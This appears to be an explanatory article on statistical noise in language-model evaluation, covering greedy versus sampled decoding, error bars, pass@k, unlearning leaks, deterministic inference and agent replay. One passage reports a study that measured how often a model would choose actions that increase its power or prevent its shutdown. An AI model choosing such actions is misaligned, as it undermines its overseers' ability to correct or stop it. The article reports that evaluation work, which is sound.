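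Comparing two models question by question reduces the error in the measured difference, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Wang, who works at Meta, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, when a typical model gets half of them right. If the evaluator draws one answer per problem and compares only the overall scores, the models have to differ by about 11 points to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Either comparing them problem by problem or averaging many answers to each problem lowers this to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

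The two steps work well together because they remove different errors. Pairing mostly cancels differences in difficulty, and what remains is largely noise in the answers, which averaging removes. Wang measured both kinds of noise across many benchmarks and model pairs, and found that the noise in the answers was usually the larger one in paired comparisons. An evaluator who uses a single answer per question is therefore often giving up most of the precision that the benchmark could provide. (Coupled generation can also reduce this noise.)

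### Greedy and sampled scores on older models

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with plain sampling on seven benchmarks. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters, and drew between 16 and 128 answers to each question. The models date from 2023 and 2024, which makes them old, and none of them is a reasoning model. The table gives the greedy score first and the average sampled score second:

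| Model | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (school math) | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | AlpacaEval 2 (open requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 / 84.1 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 82.6 / 82.4 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 26.8 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7 / 48.2 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 64.4 / 61.7 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 / 25.9 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 15.4 / 13.0 |

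All seven models scored higher with greedy decoding on programming and school math, sometimes by a wide margin. Six of the seven scored higher with sampling on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges responses to everyday requests. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because AlpacaEval's requests are simpler and more open-ended.

Part of the gap in programming probably comes from unlikely tokens. Song and colleagues sampled from the full vocabulary at temperature 1, and one unsuitable token can break a program. Truncated sampling might have closed some of the gap, so the result is not strong evidence that greedy decoding beats the settings most products use. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, than for Llama-3-8B. In Roig's newer tests with questions about documents, temperature rarely changed a model's accuracy by more than three points.

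The choice of decoder can also change whether one model leads another. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B effectively tied with greedy decoding, scoring 23.7 and 23.5. With sampling, Llama led by 18.4 to 16.1.

An example from Song and colleagues shows how lucky a greedy answer can be. The problem is to find how many of ten karate classes a boy can miss if the classes cost $60 in total and his parents won't pay again if the cost per class he attends exceeds $10. He has to attend six, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was four, but only 11% of its 128 sampled answers were right. The greedy response correctly calculated that each class costs $6, but then subtracted 6 from 10, which takes dollars away from classes. Song and colleagues present this as a success for greedy decoding, and a test that scored only the final greedy answer would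 mark it correct despite the wrong method.

Song and colleagues also found that Llama-3-8B would beat GPT-4-Turbo on MMLU-Redux, GSM8K and HumanEval if someone who knew the correct answers picked the best of its N samples. This is pass@N, and it compares many attempts by Llama-3-8B with one by GPT-4-Turbo. It is also a poor measure for multiple-choice questions such as MMLU-Redux's, because random guessing among four options will hit the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time.

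A more realistic test replaces the person who knows the answers with a reward model, a network trained to rate responses. When a good reward model chose among only eight samples, Llama-3-8B still beat GPT-4-Turbo's usual score on GSM8K. But the reward models fell well short of perfect selection, often failing to pick a correct answer that the small model had produced.

### Why evaluators of reasoning models stopped using greedy decoding

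DeepSeek dropped greedy decoding when it evaluated its first major reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on the model, found that greedy decoding made long responses more repetitive and that scores varied a lot between checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages of training. Looping explains the repetition. The variation is to be expected, because a small change in probability can lead greedy decoding to a completely different answer.

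Instead, DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 and averaged the results. It drew 64 answers per question for AIME and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), 16 for two other benchmarks, and 8 for a programming test. These settings differ from both plain sampling and the ones DeepSeek used in reinforcement learning. The temperature in training was 1 in the first stage, and DeepSeek lowered it to 0.7 in the second because higher values had begun to produce incoherent text.

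On AIME 2024, R1's average accuracy was 79.8%, its majority vote over 64 samples scored 86.7%, and its pass@64 was 90.0%. Of the 30 problems, it solved 27 at least once in 64 attempts, and the right answer was the most common one for 26. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's responses gained much more from voting, which raised its score from an average of 55.5% to 83.3%. On many problems, the right answer was the most common one even though the model often answered incorrectly.

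The variance formula gives a rough estimate of the error in R1's 79.8%. With 64 answers to each of 30 problems, the error from sampling answers is below one point. The error from the choice of problems is between about 5 and 7 points, depending on how much the 27 solved problems differ in difficulty. Adding more problems would therefore improve the estimate of R1's general ability in contest math, while drawing more answers would hardly help.

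Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores vary between seeds by running nine reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on three math benchmarks. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper end of this range is impossible if answers are independent, because the standard deviation on 30 right-or-wrong questions is then at most 9.1 points. The larger figures are presumably gaps between the best and worst runs. In their main results, which average ten runs, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 were mostly between 3 and 7 points.

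Variation of this size was enough to account for several published improvements. The makers of the Open-RS models had started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models under the same conditions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
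| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across single runs. An average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run, so DeepScaleR's gain of about eight points on each test is hard to explain by luck in sampling, but the Open-RS gains could easily be luck. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small.

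Averaging over ten seeds reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the larger error from the choice of problems. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the standard deviation between runs is 4.8 points, so the average of ten runs on these 30 problems has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Applying the variance formula to the same figures gives an error of about 6.7 points from the choice of problems. Wang's main objection to error bars based only on repeated runs is that they omit this error.

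Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and found that a model's average accuracy could change by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but more variation between runs. Low temperatures lowered these reasoning models' math scores, whereas greedy decoding mostly raised math scores for the older models that Song and colleagues tested.

They advise comparing models with each set to its own best temperature. This is compatible with Miller's advice, because Miller objects to changing the temperature to reduce noise, and they change it to show each model at its best. Reporting the best of eleven temperatures on 30 questions would inflate the score, just as reporting the best of ten seeds does, so the evaluator should choose the temperature using a separate set of questions.

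### How evaluators report samples and error bars in 2026

Many benchmarks now test agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, and these tests are expensive to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) write in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers therefore report a single run per task. They collected 60,000 runs from three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points, so a reported improvement of two or three points could easily be noise.

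Scores on single tasks vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes an expense-reimbursement task that each model attempted three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which *SaaS-Bench* takes as a sign of deterministic failure. Three runs are too few to establish that, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

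Independent testers follow a mixture of practices. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the company's index of leading models combines nine benchmarks. It runs four of them once per question, three of them three times and two of them five times. The repeats mostly go to the smaller tests. To show what this achieves, the last column below gives the standard error for a model with 50% accuracy, if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1:

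| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Runs of each | Illustrative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 4.6 |
| CritPt (hard subset) | 40 | 5 | 5.4 |

One run of a large test is much more precise than several runs of a small one. Even with unlimited runs, a score on the 40 CritPt problems would have an error of 4.6 points.

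Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else. A ranking that includes both kinds therefore compares greedy accuracy with average accuracy, although both appear as pass@1. (For the many new models that ignore or reject the setting, the developer's default applies.)

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on a set of AIME-style problems, and 8 times on a set of hard math questions. Its charts show error bars of one standard error in each direction. These bars are easy to misread, because two of them can fail to overlap even when the difference between the scores is not statistically significant. If two equally long bars just touch and the errors are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16%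 of the time.

Some evaluators have also begun to report pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed. For a task with success probability p, this is p^k. A model with p = 0.9 has a pass^5 of 59%, and one with p = 0.4 has a pass^5 of 1%. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both pass^k, as a pessimistic bound on performance, and pass@k, as an optimistic one. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for one of its additional tests, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks.

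### Which score answers which question

The best way to compare two models is usually to give them the same questions, average each model's accuracy on each question over several samples, and compare those averages question by question. A paired comparison of greedy answers is also valid, but it only shows which model has the better greedy answers. If the budget is fixed and new questions are available, adding questions is better than adding samples, because it reduces the variance from both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. If no new questions are available, taking more samples is the next best option.

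Anyone forecasting a product's performance should test it with the product's own decoder. That usually means measuring average accuracy at the product's settings, but if the product samples 20 answers and returns the most common one, it means measuring the accuracy of that majority vote. Pass@k would be far too high for most products, because a customer who gets a wrong answer doesn't benefit from a right one the model might have given. If a customer needs the same task to work every day, pass^k is closer to what matters. The benchmark's questions also have to resemble the customers' questions, and taking more samples can't make up for a mismatch.

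Pass@k is most useful for finding out what a model can do at all, if something other than luck can pick out the right answer. A programmer can run tests on 100 candidate programs and keep one that works, and a mathematician can use software to check proofs. Large values of k also help separate new abilities from greater consistency. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points at pass@1 but only 0.2 at pass@10. Its extra training had mostly made it more reliable on problems the starting model could already solve in a few tries. By contrast, s1.1-7B, which was trained on another model's written reasoning, beat its starting model by 5.7 points at pass@1 and 13.5 at pass@10.

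Even many samples give only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 64 samples will contain a solution only about 6% of the time.

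## Whether models should be tested and run deterministically

A greedy test shows one answer to each request, so it can't reveal a different answer that the model gives only occasionally. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain request 1% of the time, and greedy decoding produces a different response. An evaluator could run the greedy test a thousand times without seeing the harmful one. With plain sampling, the chance of seeing it at least once follows the formula for pass@k, and is 63% with 100 samples and 95% with about 300. For any response with a small probability q, a 95% chance of seeing it takes roughly 3/q samples, so a one-in-a-million response needs about three million.

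By the same formula, an evaluator who sees no harmful response in 1,000 samples can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below about 0.3%. If a million customers sent the same request, a 0.3% chance would mean about 3,000 harmful responses.

### What models retain after unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular information from a model, such as private data or the contents of a book. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that tests that use greedy decoding make unlearning look more successful than it is. They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. A program counted an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword.

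The model appeared to have forgotten the books when judged by its greedy answers. The researchers also sampled answers and calculated an upper limit on the chance of a leak for each question. This limit, at 95% confidence, is the highest leak rate that would have at least a 5% chance of producing as few leaks as they observed. The limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

The upper limit is higher than the estimated leak rate, especially when there are few samples. With 20 samples and no leaks, the limit is 14%. With 1,024 samples, the number the researchers drew in other tests, it reaches 10% when about 8.5% of the answers leak.

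Scholten and colleagues also used TOFU, a test in which a small model has to forget some of 200 invented authors. They sampled 1,024 answers to one question and scored each by its overlap with the correct answer. Unlearning methods with identical greedy scores had clearly different spreads of sampled scores. For two older methods, the average sampled score matched the greedy score across the test, but the sampled scores varied considerably, so some answers revealed much more than the greedy answer did.

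Graded scores like these need more samples than yes-or-no ones. The researchers' limit on the chance of exceeding a chosen score is the observed share of such answers plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 1,024 samples, the extra term is 3.8 percentage points, so the limit can't fall below 3.8% even if no answer exceeds the score. For a yes-or-no measure with no leaks, the limit would be 0.3%.

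The same approach works for harmful answers. Scholten and colleagues tested three small open models and found that a classifier rated their sampled answers to harmful requests as more toxic, on average, than their greedy answers. All these results apply to fixed prompt wordings, and the researchers note that their limits don't cover other wordings.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

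A developer may test a thousand requests before release, whereas a popular model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate from a small test how bad the worst request in a much larger set would be. They measured the probability that each request would produce the behavior, rather than recording only whether it did. Two requests may both get a safe answer even when one has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-fifty chance.

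They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. They then extend the line to rarer requests. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the highest probability is 10^-6 among 100 requests and 10^-4 among 1,000. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, the forecast is about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and 10^-1.8, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

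In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 topics. Jones and colleagues computed how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

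Jones and colleagues also found that the combined risk over many requests can be high even when no single request is likely to produce the behavior.

They also had a model choose between two actions, one of which would, for example, increase its power or prevent a shutdown, and varied the role that its instructions assigned to it. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that action under any role were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no role in the small test had raised the probability above 50%.

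The probability of a bad action is useful to know even for a product that decodes greedily, because it shows how close that action is to becoming the greedy choice.

These forecasts assume that later requests resemble the tested ones, which may not hold if users adapt their requests to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues checked the method only on sets up to a thousand times as large as the test. Forecasting from a thousand requests to a billion would extrapolate a thousand times further than that.

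### Where exact repetition helps

Repeating a run exactly makes it easier to explain the rare failures that sampling finds. Suppose an assistant deletes the wrong file once in a thousand runs. A developer who can't repeat the failed run will need another thousand runs, on average, to see the failure again. If the seed was recorded and the arithmetic is batch-invariant, the developer can reproduce the failure immediately and look for the step that went wrong.

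Rerunning the seed that produced a failure may not show that a repair worked. If the repair changed the model or the prompt, the same seed gives a new random sample, and the failure would probably disappear even if the repair had not made it less likely. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below one in a thousand, the developer needs about 3,000 runs with different seeds and no failures.

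Exact repetition is more conclusive when a change should not affect the model's output. Developers use regression tests to check that new code hasn't broken something that used to work. If they change only the program that stores the replies, and the model repeats its replies exactly, any difference points to a mistake. If 1% of 2,000 test replies vary by chance, each run of the tests produces about 20 false alarms.

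An auditor may want to rerun a model to check that a logged reply came from it. Du and colleagues point out that an audit copy in another number format may fail to reproduce the log, even if each copy repeats its own output exactly. They got perfect agreement by running BF16 and FP16 side by side and using FP32 to settle disagreements, but this took about twice as much computing. Recording the format with each reply takes less computing. An auditor who only wants to know what the system told a customer needs just the saved text.

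Exact arithmetic may also help to keep reinforcement learning stable, as Thinking Machines Lab's training runs suggested.

### The argument against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) wrote *Stochastic CHAOS* in reply to Thinking Machines Lab's work on batch-invariant programs. They accept determinism for debugging, regression tests and some reinforcement learning, but argue that it should not be the default. In their view, a language model represents a distribution of possible answers, and forcing it to give one answer hides its uncertainty, abilities and risks.

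Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means the same request always produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means the probabilities of different outputs stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches, even though individual outputs differ. Semantic stability means an answer keeps the same meaning across repeated sampling and small changes of wording. The researchers want developers to prioritize distributional reproducibility and semantic stability over bitwise determinism.

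They make four claims: that determinism encourages models to memorize benchmarks, suppresses abilities, hides alternative lines of reasoning, and makes models look safer than they are. To support them, they compared one greedy output with several samples, usually drawn at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. The table gives one result for each claim:

| Test | Model | Greedy | With samples | Use of the samples |
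|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept after rewording | GPT-4o | 75–84% | 87–93% | Majority vote of 10 |
| Summaries that meet all instructions | Llama 3 | 48% | 64% | Best of 8 |
| Reasoning problems solved | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | Any of 16 correct |
| Requests with a harmful answer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | Any of 8 harmful |

**Memorization.** In the rewording experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four tasks from GLUE, an older collection of language tests. They divided each model's accuracy on reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. Voting gave a higher ratio than greedy decoding in almost every case, although Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B did slightly better with greedy decoding at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

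This ratio can be higher for a worse decoder. A decoder that scores 90% on the originals and 72% on the reworded questions has a ratio of 0.80, while one that scores 80% and 68% has a ratio of 0.85 despite being less accurate on both. Voting should make little difference if the model answers with a single letter, because a vote is then a noisier way to find the letter that greedy decoding picks. For voting to improve accuracy, there would need to be several routes to the same answer, as with Z in the A-B-C-D example.

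The link between greedy decoding and memorization is weaker still. Developers can overfit to a benchmark with any decoder if they keep tuning models on the same questions. Comparing decoders on finished models doesn't show that greedy decoding caused any overfitting.

**Suppressed abilities.** In the study, models used a few labeled examples to classify new texts by sentiment or sarcasm. For most models, a vote among 16 samples beat greedy decoding by 8 to 22 percentage points. Llama 3 70B, one of the stronger models, gained only about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

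The summaries had to meet requirements such as a given length or style. For each request, Joshi and colleagues generated eight summaries and chose the best using the same scores they then used to evaluate it. One score compared the summary with a human-written one, which a real product would not have. The reported results also don't quite agree, since the table implies gains of 16 points for Llama 3 and 19 for Mixtral 8x22B, while the chart shows both gains between 10 and 13.

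**Reasoning.** A problem counted as solved if any of the 16 samples had the right answer (pass@16). Lucky guesses inflate this score, especially on the one benchmark of the three with yes-or-no questions. Still, the comparison shows that greedy decoding can miss answers the model sometimes reaches when sampled.

**Safety.** The last row of the table compares one greedy answer with eight sampled answers, any of which could be harmful. If each sample had a 4% chance of being harmful on every request, eight samples would include at least one harmful answer 28% of the time, and 4% is close to the greedy rate of 3%. But the single-sample rate could be much higher if a few requests produced most of the harmful answers, so these figures can't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of trying eight times.

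Joshi and colleagues also conclude that greedy testing misses more of the risk in more capable models. The share of the eight-sample risk that it missed rose from 20% for Phi-2, a small model, to 89% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. But the gap between the eight-sample and greedy rates was 25 to 27 percentage points for five of the seven models. Among those five, the share rose mainly because the greedy rate fell from 30% to 3%.

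Some of these figures may not be measurements. The researchers describe the values in their reasoning table as "simulated", introduce the pattern in the safety table with "in our simulations", and label one chart of the sentiment and sarcasm results a placeholder. The figures are therefore weak evidence about real models. The arithmetic of rare outputs and the results of Scholten and colleagues don't depend on them.

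### Deterministic arithmetic with many seeds

Joshi and colleagues changed the decoder in these experiments but didn't compare ordinary arithmetic with batch-invariant arithmetic, so their results don't show that Thinking Machines Lab's method does any harm. They connect the choice of decoder to the arithmetic by defining bitwise determinism as requiring a decoder that doesn't sample. But the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang also work with sampling.

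In these modes, new seeds still give varied answers, and reusing a recorded seed reproduces the same answer. An evaluator could test 100 requests with 300 seeds each and save all 30,000 answers with their seeds. If the 217th answer to one request is harmful, the evaluator can reproduce it exactly and use the other 299 to help estimate how often that request produces harmful answers.

This arrangement also helps achieve Joshi and colleagues' goal of stable probabilities. They want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than "uncontrolled numeric noise", and batch-invariant arithmetic removes the noise that comes from changing batches.

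Their criticism of tests that rely on one greedy answer survives this reply, and semantic stability still needs a separate test with reworded requests.

Deterministic inference can preserve these abilities. A vote among ten samples works just as well when each sample has a different recorded seed. The vote fails only if the evaluator decodes greedily or gives all ten the same seed.

Exact repetition still takes extra computing time, which may matter when the aim is to find rare outputs. If deterministic mode takes 34% longer, as in LMSYS's early tests, the time needed for 300 ordinary samples produces only about 224 deterministic ones, and the chance of seeing a response that occurs 1% of the time falls from 95% to 89%. An evaluator who only needs to count harmful answers may be better off using the faster mode and saving the texts. Deterministic mode is more useful if someone will need to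 reproduce the failures.

### Greedy or sampled products

Greedy decoding makes some of a product's failures disappear and others affect every customer who sends the same request. Suppose 10,000 customers send a request that the model answers wrongly 1% of the time when sampling. With sampling, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer. With greedy decoding, none will if the greedy answer is right, and all 10,000 will if it is wrong.

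The greedy failure is easier to find before release, because one test of that request reveals it. But if a wording that nobody tested produces a wrong answer, every customer who uses that wording gets the same wrong answer. Joshi and colleagues add that determinism makes a harmful output reliably repeatable once someone has found a request that produces it. With sampling, by contrast, a user can keep trying the same request until a rare harmful answer appears.

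Scholten and colleagues tried making a model's answers less variable only on the topics it was supposed to forget. They added a term to the unlearning objective that rewards low entropy on questions about those topics and slightly higher entropy on others. They also set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its top tokens passed a threshold. This substantially reduced leaks without a noticeable loss of variety elsewhere, whereas lowering the temperature for every request reduced variety on unrelated questions. The effect of the training stays in the weights, but anyone who downloads the model can leave out the temperature rule.

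### Replaying an agent

Exact repetition is harder for an agent, which acts through tools and then reads the results. Hydari and Iqbal separate the layers at which two runs can begin to differ. A replay has to control each of them:

| Layer | What can change | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | Random numbers | The seed and decoder settings |
| Model computation | Rounding, batch size, model version | The same model and programs, with controlled batching |
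| Context | Retrieved documents, memory, available tools | The exact text the model received |
| Control program | Retries, timeouts, rules for reading the output | The same program, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | Web pages, databases, files, the clock | Recorded results or a snapshot |

A seed controls only the choice of tokens, so web pages, databases and clocks can still change between runs. Suppose the customer-support agent looks up an order on Monday, finds that the parcel is lost, and approves a refund. On Tuesday, a developer reruns it with the same seed, but the database now lists the parcel as delivered. After that lookup, the model is reading different text than it did on Monday, so the same random numbers can lead to a different decision.

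To reproduce Monday's run, the developer has to give the agent Monday's database result instead of querying the database again. The replay should also return the recorded refund confirmation instead of contacting the payment system, or the customer may get the money twice.

Recorded results are enough only while the agent makes the same requests. If the developer changes the prompt and the agent asks for the customer's payment history, the recording may contain no answer. A snapshot of the whole database could supply one. If the agent asks the customer a new question, the developer would need a simulated customer to reply, and the run would no longer be a replay.

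A perfect replay covers only one set of circumstances. To estimate how often the agent wrongly approves refunds, an evaluator has to vary the circumstances as well as the seeds, for example by including lost parcels, late parcels and databases that fail to respond. Recording the seed and the tool results in each run lets the developer reproduce any failure.
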